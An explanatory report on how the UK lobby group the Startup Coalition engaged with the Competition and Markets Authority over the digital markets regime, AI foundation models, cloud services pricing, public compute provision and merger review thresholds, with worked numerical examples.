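# The Startup Coalition on AI competition, the CMA and the UK's digital markets rules

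## The group, the regulator and the rules it lobbied on

The Startup Coalition is a lobby group for British technology startups. Mike Butcher, an editor at the technology news site TechCrunch, and Jeff Lynn, co-founder of the crowdfunding platform Seedrs, founded it in 2010 as the Coalition for a Digital Economy, or Coadec. It campaigns on visas, tax reliefs for investors and technology regulation. Competition policy has become a large part of its work on regulation. The questions are how much power the state should have over the biggest digital firms, and what startups gain or lose when the state uses that power.

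The group mostly deals with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on these questions, the UK regulator for competition, mergers and consumer protection. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (the Act, or the Bill before May 2024) gave the CMA power to write rules for individual firms such as Google and Apple. While the Bill was before Parliament, the CMA also began studying the market for foundation models, which are large AI models that are trained on broad data and that other firms adapt or build products on.

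Startups rent computing power from these large firms, sell through their app stores and compete with some of their products. Many also hope to be bought by one. A startup lobby therefore has reasons to want the firms restrained, but also to worry about how a regulator does it.

### Whom the group speaks for, and who pays

Lynn and the executive director, Dom Hallas, announced the new name in June 2023 at an event with the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, according to FinTech Alliance's *Coadec rebrands as the Startup Coalition* (2023).

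The group's claims about its size have grown, but what it counts has changed. Coadec and The Entrepreneurs Network's *Tech Startup Manifesto 2022* (2022) put Coadec's network at over 2,000 startups. In a 2023 response to the CMA on cloud services, the Startup Coalition claimed over 2,500 "startups and investors". *Data* (Ali, 2025), a report on AI startups' access to data, counted over 4,000 startups, scaleups and investors together. By May 2026 the Startup Coalition (2026) was telling the CMA that it had over 4,000 startups in its "community", with no mention of investors. The group describes a network or a community, not members, so the figures are better read as a measure of how many firms it reaches than of how many it has a mandate to represent.

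The evidence on the coalition's funding is patchy. In 2014, Coadec published an early Startup Manifesto with the backing of more than 150 startups and venture capitalists. FinSMEs' *Startup Manifesto Launches in the UK* listed its sponsors as Google, the accounting software firm Intuit, the London workspace company TechHub and a firm called iHorizon. In spring 2025, Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, an investigation into the business interests of the government's AI adviser Matt Clifford, described the coalition as "funded by big tech" and reported that it received money from Google, without giving an amount. Entrepreneur First, the investment firm that Clifford co-founded, also supported the group. Its chief operating officer sat on the coalition's board, and it held stakes in at least eight companies involved with the coalition. Ministers had met the group about once a month on average to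 discuss AI regulation and copyright. A spokesperson replied that the group advocates for UK startups, so its regular meetings with ministers and officials should surprise no one.

The most recent sponsor on record is CoreWeave, an American company that rents out the processing power needed to train and run AI models. *AI Index* (Dacombe and Ali, 2026), the group's January 2026 survey of British AI companies, thanked CoreWeave for its support and included a foreword in which the company described its £2.5 billion of investment in the UK. Computer Weekly's *UK's AI plan of action needs to shift into overdrive* described the report as sponsored by CoreWeave.

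A search found no complete, current list of the group's funders, and none of these sources gives a sum. They show two links to Google and one to CoreWeave, each tied to a specific date. The two companies have different commercial interests. Google is subject to the CMA's new powers, while CoreWeave competes for AI customers with the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google. Sponsorship alone does not show that either company shaped anything the group told the CMA, and it would be a mistake to attribute the group's positions to its sponsors before examining those positions.

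### How the Act works

Ordinary competition law mostly works after the fact. The regulator has to show that a firm broke a general prohibition, such as the ban on abusing a dominant position, and the market may have changed by the time the case ends. The Act adds a procedure for the largest digital firms, in which the CMA first decides that a firm is powerful in a particular activity and then writes rules for that firm in that activity.

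The government introduced the Bill on 25 April 2023. It received royal assent on 24 May 2024, and the digital markets powers came into force on 1 January 2025. The Digital Markets Unit, the CMA team that was to run the regime, had existed since April 2021 without any of these powers.

The first step is designation with strategic market status (SMS). To designate a firm, the CMA must find all of the following:

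1. The firm carries on a digital activity with a link to the UK, for instance because a significant number of people in the UK use it.
2. It has "substantial and entrenched" market power in that activity. The CMA has to look at least five years ahead here, so a lead that new technology will probably wipe out does not count.
3. It holds a position of strategic significance. Any one of four grounds will do: the firm's size or scale in the activity, the number of other businesses that use the activity, the firm's ability to carry its power into other activities, or its influence over how other businesses behave.
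4. The corporate group turns over more than £25 billion a year worldwide, or more than £1 billion in the UK.

An SMS investigation normally takes up to nine months and includes a public consultation on the proposed decision. A designation lasts five years and applies only to the activity investigated, so designating Google in search would not let the CMA write rules for Google's cloud business.

The CMA can then impose conduct requirements on a designated firm, which are rules about how it treats users, customers or rivals. Each requirement must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and be proportionate to its aim. The Act lists the permitted types, which include requiring fair and reasonable terms and stopping a firm from favouring its own products, making users of one product take another, or restricting interoperability (the ability of other companies' products to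 work with the firm's own). The CMA has six months to investigate a suspected breach. The firm can avoid a finding of breach by showing that its conduct brings users benefits that outweigh the harm to competition, and that it could not deliver those benefits in a less restrictive way.

Pro-competition interventions go further. The CMA investigates for up to nine months whether something about the designated activity harms competition, even if the firm has broken no rule. It can then order remedies, including structural ones up to the sale of part of a business. It can also recommend action to the government or another public body.

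The CMA can fine a firm that breaks a conduct requirement or a pro-competition order up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, and can add daily penalties while the breach continues. The firm can challenge the CMA's decisions in the Competition Appeal Tribunal. For most decisions, the tribunal considers only whether the CMA acted lawfully and rationally, but it can also consider the merits of a fine.

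Lennard (2026), in *Competition and scaling*, an April 2026 speech by the CMA's strategy chief to a startup summit, said the CMA had made its first three designations by October 2025, covering Google in search and both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. Nobody appealed, and in January 2026 the CMA proposed its first conduct requirements, for Google search. It took a softer approach to the mobile platforms in February, accepting commitments from Apple and Google on app store processes and on interoperability with Apple's iOS. Shortly before the speech, it also decided to open an SMS investigation into Microsoft's business software.

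Under the turnover condition, no company with UK sales under £1 billion and worldwide sales under £25 billion can be designated, however strong its position. An AI developer with £400 million of UK sales and £8 billion worldwide could not be designated even if half the country's software ran on its model, although a much larger partner that distributes the model might be. The Act's main rules will therefore almost never bind a startup. They affect startups indirectly, through the terms on which startups buy from, sell through and compete with designated firms. The Act also requires designated firms to report certain share purchases to the CMA, which can affect a startup more directly when its own shares are being bought.

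### The CMA's review of foundation models

The foundation model review came with no such powers. The CMA launched it on 4 May 2023, nine days after the Bill, with *AI Foundation Models* (2023), a short document that set out its plan to build an early understanding of the market and how the use of these models could evolve. The initial report followed on 18 September 2023 and drew on engagement with more than 70 stakeholders, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK CMA publishes initial report on regulation of AI* (2023). The CMA used the report to propose seven principles to guide the market, which Conventus Law's *Guiding the development of AI* lists as accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency.

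The CMA had become more worried by the time it published its update in April 2024. It had counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving the same few companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia. In an AI partnership, a large firm gives an AI developer money, compute or distribution without taking it over. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the best-known example.

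The CMA's *AI Foundation Models technical update report* set out "three key risks" to fair, open and effective competition. Firms that control the inputs needed to build models, such as compute and data, might restrict access to shield themselves from competitors. Firms that already dominate consumer or business markets might use that position to steer customers towards their own AI services. Partnerships between the leading players might reinforce their existing power. The CMA also thought the market might develop winner-takes-all dynamics.

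The same report confirmed the principles, now six, with flexibility folded into choice:

- Access: developers can get the inputs they need on an ongoing basis.
- Diversity: the market sustains a range of models and model types.
- Choice: businesses and consumers have enough options to decide how they use models, and can switch.
- Fair dealing: firms do not engage in anti-competitive conduct.
- Transparency: users get the right information about what the models can and cannot do.
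- Accountability: developers and deployers answer for what the models produce.

These principles are not legally binding. If a cloud provider cuts off a startup, the startup cannot sue under the access principle, and the CMA cannot fine the provider for ignoring it. The review is better understood as a statement of what the CMA would look for when using its powers over mergers and, from 2025, under the Act.

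General searches found no submission by the Startup Coalition to the CMA's foundation model review. This is weak evidence that the group stayed silent, because the searches did not cover the CMA's own lists of the people it consulted, and the group may have been one of the 70 or so stakeholders. It has since written to the CMA on matters close to the three risks, but it did so for other inquiries, on cloud services and business software, and those papers do not show what it thought of the review.

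### What the group made of the Bill

The Startup Coalition's position on the Bill is much better documented. In written evidence to the House of Commons committee that examined the Bill in 2023, the group called its overarching mission "correct" and found "a lot in the Bill for startups to get excited about", but cautioned that "the proof will be in the delivery of the regime". It wanted the regime to help competitors compete as well as constrain the firms currently on top.

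*Building Competition* (Hallas and de Coverly Veale, 2023), a report the group published that same June, carried a foreword by Lynn. He said the Bill had encouraged him, and he quoted Hallas on startups "grappling with bed-blocking incumbents in broken markets". But he did not want a regime that ended up "lazily regulating big tech like lumbering utilities". He also had a grievance about Seedrs's attempted merger with its rival Crowdcube, which the two companies abandoned in March 2021 during a CMA investigation. He blamed a "profound misunderstanding" of how the market worked.

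The distinction between constraining incumbents and helping challengers may not matter much for conduct requirements. The CMA can impose these rules only on designated firms, so each one constrains an incumbent, and whether it also helps a challenger depends on what it requires. A rule that makes Apple open a phone feature to outside developers does both, while a rule that makes a designated firm give consumers clearer notices might do nothing for its rivals. On this reading, the group was asking the CMA to choose rules that also help challengers, which the Act leaves it free to do.

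The distinction matters more for takeovers, where the group wanted the regulator to do less. It told the committee that a pro-competitive regime would require authorities to take "a more expansive view" of mergers among challengers to large incumbents, and it asked for higher thresholds before the CMA could step in.

Its other general request was that the Digital Markets Unit make a deliberate effort to work with startups. The group told the committee that startups have "very limited capacity to engage with policy discussions" and that the unit risked a "fatal blind-spot" without such an effort. The group is surely right about capacity, because a company of eight people does not have a regulatory affairs department. A later CMA survey of businesses also found relatively low awareness of the CMA itself, particularly among smaller firms. But the argument also serves the group's own interests,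 since it named itself among the organisations the unit would need to collaborate with.

### The investor survey

The group cited its own research to the committee as evidence that regulators needed to improve. Sixty percent of investors felt that regulators had only a "basic understanding" of tech startups, and a further 22 percent felt that they had none.

The evidence presented these numbers in the present tense, with no sample size. They come from a survey that Coadec released in September 2021, a year and a half before the Bill existed. DP Tribune's *As UK gov reaches out to tech* (a repost of a report by TechCrunch, where Coadec's co-founder worked) says the survey covered "over 50 key investors". Growth Business' *Half of VCs will slash investment if Government clamps down on takeovers* says it polled about 50 venture capital firms as part of the consultation on setting up the Digital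 Markets Unit. None of the press reports explains how Coadec picked the investors.

With about 50 respondents, each answer moves the result by two percentage points. Even if Coadec had drawn the 50 at random, the margin of error on the 60 percent would be roughly 14 points either way, and a lobby group's contacts are unlikely to be a random sample. The result is still lopsided enough that sampling error alone would not reverse it. The survey suggests that many investors in contact with the group had a low opinion of regulators in 2021. It does not measure the opinion of British investors in general or show whether the low opinion was deserved.

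The CMA had recommended a lower bar for blocking takeovers by the largest digital firms, a "realistic prospect" of harm to competition rather than a likelihood above 50 percent, as City AM's *Over half of UK tech investors ready to pull capital* explained. The survey's headline finding was that half of the investors said they would significantly reduce their UK startup investment if the state restricted exits, the sales and stock market listings through which founders and investors cash in their shares. Nearly a quarter said they would stop altogether. The respondents make their living from exits, and they could threaten to cut investment without having to follow through. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, pushed back the same day, citing research by the economist Jason Furman that had found "no false positives" in merger decisions to date. The Act that Parliament passed in 2024 does not contain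 the lower bar.

The investors were not hostile to all regulation either. Seventy percent said that regulators thought only about large incumbents when they designed competition rules, and the group later made a similar complaint about the Bill. Commenting on the results, Hallas worried that the proposals could "miss some bad behavior" in markets where businesses sell to other businesses, while putting up needless barriers to takeovers.

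The CMA has since gathered contrary evidence. In her 2026 speech, Lennard reported that startups and scaleups in a CMA engagement programme did not rank competition law or merger control high among their obstacles to growth. She gave no sample size, however, and firms may hold back criticism when the regulator itself is asking. The two exercises also asked different people, and founders who are still building a company think less about exits than their investors do. The firms did tell the CMA that they wanted predictability and a clear understanding of how it thinks, which is similar to what the group had asked Parliament for in 2023.

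### A seat at the table

The group got a regular channel to the regulator about eighteen months after asking for one. At the start of 2025 the CMA launched a Growth and Investment Council of business and investor bodies, which the CMA's *Competition that drives growth and investment* (2025) presented as part of an "open door" to business. Hallas attended the meeting of 28 January 2025 with the Confederation of British Industry, the British Chambers of Commerce and others, according to the minutes published by the CMA (2025). He attended again in July 2026, when the discussion included AI, digital infrastructure and public procurement, according to the CMA's *Growth and Investment Council meeting notes* (2026).

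Under the terms of reference that the CMA updated in February 2026, the council is consultative and cannot bind the CMA. Members may not comment on specific cases during meetings, so Hallas cannot use his seat to argue for or against a particular merger or designation. He can comment on the CMA's draft annual plan and suggest where it should look next, in meetings with its chief executive, which is access most startups will never have. The CMA's minutes do not attribute remarks, so outsiders cannot tell from them what the Startup Coalition has asked for at the meetings, and its written submissions remain a better guide to its positions.

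## Access to compute and the price of cloud services

Ofcom, the communications regulator, referred the cloud services market to the CMA on 5 October 2023, according to the timeline in the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2023). The Startup Coalition made two written submissions to the investigation, one in late 2023 and one in February 2025.

The fuller argument is in the second submission. The Startup Coalition (2025) did not lay it out step by step, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

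1. AI startups need compute to build and scale their products.
2. Much of the UK's future compute will come from the hyperscalers.
3. Some ways of regulating the hyperscalers would raise startups' costs or weaken the case for building capacity in the UK.
4. So the CMA should keep the market competitive while avoiding both of those effects.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The government broadly shares the second. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expects private companies to supply the "vast majority" of the country's compute. Specialist firms such as CoreWeave, one of the group's sponsors, also rent out AI chips, so private compute does not have to come from hyperscalers. But the CMA found that the smaller cloud providers were significantly weaker than Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google in AI-related services.

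The argument depends most on its third premise, for which the group offered the least evidence. The group did not estimate how much investment a given rule would put at risk. The CMA's *Summary of final decision*, published in July 2025, found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns on cloud services "substantially above their cost of capital". Both could probably earn somewhat less in the UK and still profit from building there, although they might prefer a country that regulates them less.

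The second premise also supports a less cautious conclusion. If startups can get compute from only a few firms, they have a lot to lose when those firms set bad terms, which is a reason to regulate the terms firmly.

### Discounts and free credits

In its 2023 submission, the Startup Coalition mainly defended discounts. Cloud providers give committed spend discounts to customers who promise to spend a set amount over a period, and many also give young companies free credits for their services. The Coalition told the CMA that startups were "very protective" of anything that made cloud services cheaper, and that restricting discounts would be "highly uncompetitive". It did not comment on interoperability or on egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a provider's cloud.

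To show the market's value, the group cited an Accenture estimate that startups and smaller firms using the cloud employed 6 percent of the UK workforce. The group's footnote links to a study of AWS's impact on society, hosted on Amazon's website. The estimate may still be right, but this source is weak support for a submission about how to regulate Amazon.

By February 2025 the CMA had provisionally found that the discounts did not harm competition, and the group welcomed this. It also opposed remedies that would limit volume discounts or set a maximum length for committed spend deals.

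Critics reply that a discount can make it harder for a customer to switch providers. Suppose a company gets a discount by committing to spend £300,000 with one provider over three years. If it moves some of its work to a cheaper rival in the second year, that spending no longer counts towards the commitment, and the company may have to pay for capacity it doesn't use. The rival's price has to be low enough to offset that expense too. Credits have a similar effect more gradually, because a startup builds its product on one provider's tools while they are free. By the time the credits run out, its software and data depend on that provider.

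Ofcom had raised the first problem in its 2023 *Cloud services market study final report*, saying that these discounts can cut customers' costs but that their structure can encourage customers to use a single provider. The Open Cloud Coalition, a trade group for cloud providers, argued in its response to the provisional decision that smaller providers "cannot realistically compete" for customers tied into multi-year contracts, and wanted the new digital markets powers to cover these agreements.

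The CMA's final decision mostly agreed with the Startup Coalition. The CMA accepted that committed spend agreements were widespread and influenced where customers placed their work. But it found that other providers could match them profitably, and so concluded that the agreements did not harm competition "in their current form and application". It was more cautious about credits. It said smaller providers might be unable to match those offered by Microsoft, AWS and Google, and although it found no harm "at present", it said harm could arise if the credits became more valuable or their scope changed.

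These findings concern competition between providers and don't establish that a startup saves money over its lifetime, since one that pays nothing for two years might then pay more for the next five. The CMA found that fewer than 1 percent of customers switch provider each year, and that few small and medium-sized customers use several providers at once. The group supplied no data on what startups pay after their credits end, which would be needed to settle the question.

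### Who pays egress fees

The group was much less certain about egress fees and had no strong view on whether they held back competition. It told the CMA in 2025 that the vast majority of UK startups pay none because they stay within a free allowance, and that charges begin only when a startup moves more than 100 GB, or 200 GB in some cases. It worried that if the CMA stopped providers from charging the fees, providers might recover the money from startups "by stealth".

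An example with invented prices shows when that worry is justified. A startup moves 150 GB out of its provider's cloud each month, and a large firm moves 50 TB (50,000 GB). The first 100 GB are free, and each further GB costs 7 pence. The startup spends £2,000 a month on other cloud services, and the large firm spends £100,000. A regulator then bans the fee, and the provider raises all its other prices by 2 percent.

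| Per month | Startup | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Data above the free allowance | 50 GB | 49,900 GB |
| Egress bill before the ban | £3.50 | £3,493 |
| Extra cost of the 2 percent rise | £40 | £2,000 |
| Net effect | £36.50 worse off | £1,493 better off |

The startup loses whenever 2 percent of its other cloud spending exceeds its old egress bill. In this example, that happens once it spends more than £175 a month, which almost any working startup would. A startup that never exceeded the free allowance loses from any price rise. One that uses free credits pays no more at first, but its credits run out sooner.

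Competition could prevent this if the cost of switching providers were low enough. If a rival keeps its old prices, the startup can save £40 a month by moving. If the move takes £3,000 of an engineer's time, it needs more than six years to pay for itself, so the startup stays. If common technical standards cut that cost to £300, the move pays for itself in under eight months, and the provider has a reason not to raise its prices. Startups that have not yet chosen a provider can also pick the cheaper one, but a provider can win them with credits and still charge its existing customers more.

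The rival must also be able to afford to keep its old prices. If the fee had covered a real cost and every provider was only breaking even, providers would pass that cost on even in a very competitive market. The CMA's finding of high returns suggests that Microsoft and AWS, at least, could absorb a loss of this size. But the CMA also found that both had significant market power, so customers can't count on competition to make them absorb it. The group's worry is therefore reasonable, though it had no evidence that providers would pass the loss on.

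The Startup Coalition's claim that egress fees rarely affect startups is harder to reconcile with the CMA's findings. The CMA called the fees a "key commercial barrier" to switching and to using several clouds, and said they weighed particularly on smaller customers and on those with a lot of stored data, relative to what they spend. The two accounts may differ because the group seems to have had monthly bills in mind. A fee that almost never appears on a startup's monthly bill can still discourage it from switching, because it would have to move everything it has stored. If the startup in the example has 20 TB of training data, moving it all in one month would cost £1,393 at the same rate, or about 70 percent of its usual monthly spending.

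The example also suggests that startups have more to gain from easier switching than from cheaper data transfers. The group supported interoperability in the same submission, arguing that young companies need customers who can easily try new products. It gave the subject one short paragraph and proposed no remedy.

### Waiting to see on AI

The group called it "encouraging" that the CMA was taking a "wait and see approach" to AI's effect on cloud competition. The CMA kept to that approach in its final decision. It found that AI had "yet to materially alter the competitive dynamics" of cloud services and played only a limited role in customers' choice of provider, but was likely to matter more over time.

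Part of the CMA's reasoning was that only a small number of customers, mainly AI model developers, rented the specialised chips used for AI. That makes AI a small part of a market in which customers spent £10.5 billion in 2024. But for a startup that trains its own models, those chips may be most of its cloud bill. AI startups could still have too few suppliers to choose from, even if the CMA is right that AI has not changed the cloud market as a whole.

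Waiting also carries a risk. Judging by the switching figures, a company that chooses a provider for its AI services today will probably still be with that provider when the CMA decides it has enough evidence. The group did not discuss this risk. It welcomed the CMA's patience, then asked the regulator not to damage the case for investing in UK compute.

### What the CMA did in 2026

The CMA's 2025 investigation found that competition was "not working well". Microsoft and AWS each held 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic cloud infrastructure across the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google held 5 to 10 percent. The CMA calculated that prices 5 percent above a competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year. It issued no order, but recommended that its board give priority to SMS investigations into Microsoft's and AWS's cloud services.

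The board chose otherwise in March 2026. As the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) explained, it would investigate Microsoft's business software, which also gave it a route to the licensing problem the cloud investigation had found, and would continue talking to both companies about cloud. In return it had a list of changes:

- Microsoft and AWS would let UK customers move their data out free of charge when switching, for at least 180 days. Microsoft had allowed 60 days and AWS 90.
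- A customer would qualify even if it moved only one service.
- Customers using several clouds would pay no more than cost to move data between them.
- Both companies would connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, and give rivals a way to request better technical links.

The switching terms would have helped the startup in the example with its 20 TB. They would do little for its monthly bill if the 150 GB goes to its own users, since the changes cover only switching and the use of several clouds. Charging at cost also addresses part of the group's worry about hidden rises in other prices, because the provider loses only its profit on the transfer. The CMA's plan has both companies report on take-up and on requests for technical links, but it includes no check on whether they raise those prices.

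Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* described the commitments as non-binding. This is true for the CMA, which can't fine either company for dropping them. Customers are in a somewhat stronger position, since both companies agreed to write the egress terms into their UK contracts. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, said in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that voluntary arrangements outside the SMS framework "will not provide real impact".

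The CMA gave a progress update on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (2026) reports that AWS and Microsoft had dropped the switching fees and begun linking their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems between providers, and planned another update for spring 2027. It is keeping a full SMS investigation into cloud under review, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). In November it began collecting evidence from developers on access management and on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

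The CMA has thus shifted its attention from fees to technical barriers. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, called the end of egress fees "benignly unproductive" and wanted lawmakers to tackle how hyperscalers bundle their products instead. Like the Startup Coalition, they doubted that the fees were the main problem, but they saw that as a reason for more intervention.

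### Public and private compute

Besides regulating the hyperscalers, the government could buy compute for startups. The group asked it to do so before either cloud submission reached a conclusion about AI. *The UK's AI Startup Roadmap* (2023), written with the think tanks Onward and the Tony Blair Institute, drew on input from over 50 founders of AI startups. The founders named compute as one of four main obstacles, along with capital, talent and unclear regulation.

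According to the launch summary from the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, the proposals were that the government should buy more graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), let startups use the national AI Research Resource, and form partnerships to use private cloud capacity. It should also fund research into alternatives to today's chips. *Hard to Compute*, a 2025 Startup Coalition report by Dacombe, Veselukha and Ali, again argued for a mix of public and private capacity, with some of it reserved for secure and sovereign uses. The report also argued that the government should treat startups as suppliers, from chip design to data centres, and not just as users.

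The government has since done much of what the 2023 report recommended. Its July 2025 roadmap committed over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, using dedicated supercomputers and rented cloud capacity. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second. According to Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups*, the government then opened the resource to startups, with access worth about £20 million a year. Its Sovereign AI unit, which backs British AI companies, announced in June 2026 that it was doubling the amount available to the startups it supports.

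Demand is far larger. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported that the unit had received over 200 applications in three months for more than 67 million GPU hours, equivalent to about 7,600 chips running continuously for a year. At an assumed price of £2 per GPU hour, £20 million buys 10 million hours, so even twice that budget would cover less than a third of the requests. Applicants have good reason to ask for a lot of compute when it is free, but the gap is wide enough that most AI startups will keep renting from private providers.

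Some of that private capacity is coming from outside the three big cloud companies. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reported that the cloud company Nebius had pledged roughly £1.7 billion to bring its UK AI capacity to 65 megawatts by 2027, and that the chipmaker AMD had committed up to £2 billion over five years. The Startup Coalition had warned the CMA against damaging the case for investment in UK compute, but at least one project has been set back by the power grid instead. In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew as the main customer for a data centre in Essex after its developer, Nscale, learned that the site could not connect to the grid until the 2030s, according to Telecompaper's *UK Weekly* (2026).

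## Acquisitions and AI partnerships

The Startup Coalition has objected to the CMA's handling of takeovers since at least 2020. That year, when it was still called Coadec, it wrote to the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, about the CMA's "eleventh-hour interventions" in technology deals. Hellard's *Competition regulator "killing" UK startups with last-minute interventions* mentioned two recent examples, Just Eat's merger with Takeaway.com and Amazon's investment in Deliveroo. Hallas wrote that such interventions "starve scaling companies of capital at the very moment they need it most".

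The CMA responded by citing a speech by its chair, Andrew Tyrie, who said there had "probably been underenforcement of merger control in digital markets". It cleared both deals later that year, but the companies had lost time. Delay was a large part of Hallas's complaint, and a company running out of money may not survive a long review.

### The exit argument

The Startup Coalition explained its reasoning more fully in its 2023 evidence on the Bill. Investors fund startups because they expect a profitable exit, and the group thought that bad experiences at Deliveroo, Wise and THG had put a generation of founders off listing in the UK, which makes takeovers more important. If merger review becomes stricter or harder to predict, the CMA blocks some sales, delays others and discourages some buyers from bidding. Investors then expect to earn less, so they fund fewer startups, including some that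 would have challenged the large incumbents. The group added that founders who sell often invest in other startups, so a lost exit also reduces funding for later companies.

Few people dispute that investors want exits or that takeovers supply many of them. There is also some evidence that takeovers encourage venture funding. In a 2017 study of many countries, Phillips and Zhdanov found that venture investment tended to be higher after periods of more takeover activity, although a technology boom could raise both.

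The size of merger review's effect is much less clear. Suppose that takeovers bring in 80 percent of the money investors get back from startups, and that a tenth of this comes from buyers big enough to concern the CMA. If the CMA blocked one in five of those sales, and the startups then sold to someone else for half the price, investors would lose 0.8 percent of their total proceeds. If half of the takeover money came from such buyers, the loss would be 4 percent. These figures are invented and leave out buyers who never bid because they fear a long review, but they suggest that the argument depends heavily on how much startups rely on a few very large buyers. The group gave no figure for this.

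The main objection is that the buyer may be the incumbent that the startup was going to challenge. The exit then rewards investors for funding a competitor, but also ends the competition between the two companies. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimated in 2021 that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the pharmaceutical acquisitions they studied were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer shut down the target's project to prevent competition. That percentage may not apply to software, which differs from the drug industry, but software incumbents have the same incentive to buy potential competitors and shut down their projects.

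*Merger Policy, Competition and Innovation Leadership*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argues the opposite. It found "no hard evidence" for presuming that takeovers by major technology companies reduce competition, and warned that aggressive enforcement would cut funding for British startups. Evidence is lacking partly because nobody can observe what a startup would have become if it had stayed independent. Article 19 (2025), a free expression group that also campaigns on technology companies' power, cited the competition lawyer Simon Holmes, who called it a misconception that mergers are inherently good for investment and thought their effect depended on the deal.

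The Startup Coalition partly avoids the objection by emphasising mergers between challengers, which could produce a stronger rival to an incumbent. But its argument about investors' returns applies equally to a sale to Google, which would not have that benefit.

### What the group wanted from the Bill

The group's evidence objected to three parts of the Bill's merger rules.

The Startup Coalition first wanted to raise the stake at which SMS firms had to start reporting share purchases from 15 to 25 percent, because it feared that the lower figure would catch ordinary venture funding rounds. The Bill also required them to report again when a stake passed 25 and 50 percent. The group pointed out that the National Security and Investment Act used 25 percent. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a buyer crossing 25 percent in a sensitive sector under that Act needs government approval,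 while an SMS firm only has to tell the CMA and wait.

The Startup Coalition also wanted to raise the revenue threshold in the CMA's share of supply test. Under this test, the CMA can review a merger if the firms together supply at least 25 percent of some category of goods or services in the UK and the merger increases that share. The Bill added a condition that at least one of the firms must have UK turnover above £10 million, which BEIS, then the business department, had described as a "safe harbour" for small firms. The Coalition called the figure "very low" by international standards but did not propose another. A higher figure would exempt more mergers between startups from review under this test, but not a startup's sale to Amazon, because Amazon's turnover would still meet the condition.

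Its last complaint was that the CMA could choose the category, and so define market share "however narrowly it chooses".

Parliament made none of these changes. The Act starts reporting at 15 percent, keeps the £10 million condition and lets the CMA apply the share of supply test to goods or services "of any description". The Act did help sellers by raising the turnover at which the CMA can review a takeover regardless of market share from £70 million to £100 million.

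The Act also created what the law firm BCLP calls the "large acquirer test", which the group's evidence did not mention. The CMA can now review a deal if one firm supplies at least 33 percent of some category and has UK turnover above £350 million, as long as the other firm has a link to the UK. The two don't have to compete, and the startup doesn't need any revenue. The test probably matters more for exits than any of the three provisions the group complained about, because it covers the buyers with the most money.

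### Reporting and reviewing a 20 percent stake

Suppose an SMS firm with no existing stake buys 20 percent of a British AI startup for £30 million. The firm must report the deal under the Act's part on *Digital Markets* because its stake passes 15 percent and it is paying at least £25 million. The CMA has five working days to confirm that the report is complete, and the firm must then wait five more working days before going ahead. If reporting started at 25 percent, as the group wanted, the firm would not have to report the deal.

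| Purchase by an SMS firm with no earlier stake | Report under the Act? | Report if the threshold were 25 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent for £30 million | No | No |
| 20 percent for £20 million | No | No |
| 20 percent for £30 million | Yes | No |
| 30 percent for £45 million | Yes | Yes |

The £25 million condition, which the group also left out of its evidence, excludes most early funding rounds. An investment of £25 million buys 25 percent of a company worth £100 million, or 15 percent of one worth about £167 million. The group's change would therefore mainly have affected stakes of 15 to 25 percent in companies worth more than £100 million, not the early-stage companies that the group describes as its focus.

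The CMA's *Guidance on the mergers reporting requirements for SMS firms* (2024) counts both earlier payments for shares in the same company and goods or services provided instead of cash towards the £25 million threshold. An SMS firm that paid for its 20 percent stake with £10 million in cash and £20 million of cloud services would still have to report. The duty applies to deals in every industry, not just the activity for which the CMA designated the firm.

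A report does not by itself start a review. To review the 20 percent purchase, the CMA would have to show that the SMS firm was gaining at least material influence over the startup. This is the lowest level of control that counts under UK merger law. It means the ability to affect the startup's commercial policy, such as its strategy, budget or choice of senior managers, whether or not the firm uses that ability. The CMA says in its general merger guidance that a shareholder with only the usual minority protections is unlikely to have material influence. A board seat could help establish it, as could a supply agreement that leaves the startup dependent on its investor.

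The deal must also pass one of the tests based on turnover or share of supply. If the startup has UK sales of £2 million, and the SMS firm has a third of some UK market and a turnover above £350 million, the deal meets the large acquirer test. So the CMA could probably review the purchase if it included a board seat and an agreement making the SMS firm the startup's only source of compute. It probably could not review a purely passive stake, even though the firm would have to report it. If the firm bought only 12 percent, with the same board seat and compute agreement, it would not have to report the deal, but the CMA might still be able to review it.

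Raising the reporting threshold would therefore not have removed any deal from the CMA's jurisdiction. It would have saved some investors a wait of about two weeks and given the CMA less warning of deals it might want to examine.

### Crowdcube and Seedrs

The group's main example of harmful merger control is Crowdcube's failed attempt to buy Seedrs. Lynn co-founded both Seedrs and the group. He disclosed this in his foreword to *Building Competition*, by Hallas and de Coverly Veale, but the group's written evidence to Parliament cited the merger without mentioning his connection to Seedrs.

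Crowdcube and Seedrs signed their merger deal in October 2020. The CMA's *Crowdcube / Seedrs merger inquiry* (2020) records that the companies asked to go straight to an in-depth investigation. On 24 March 2021 the CMA provisionally found that the merger would substantially reduce competition, and that blocking it was probably the only effective remedy. The companies abandoned the merger the next day, so the CMA never made a final decision.

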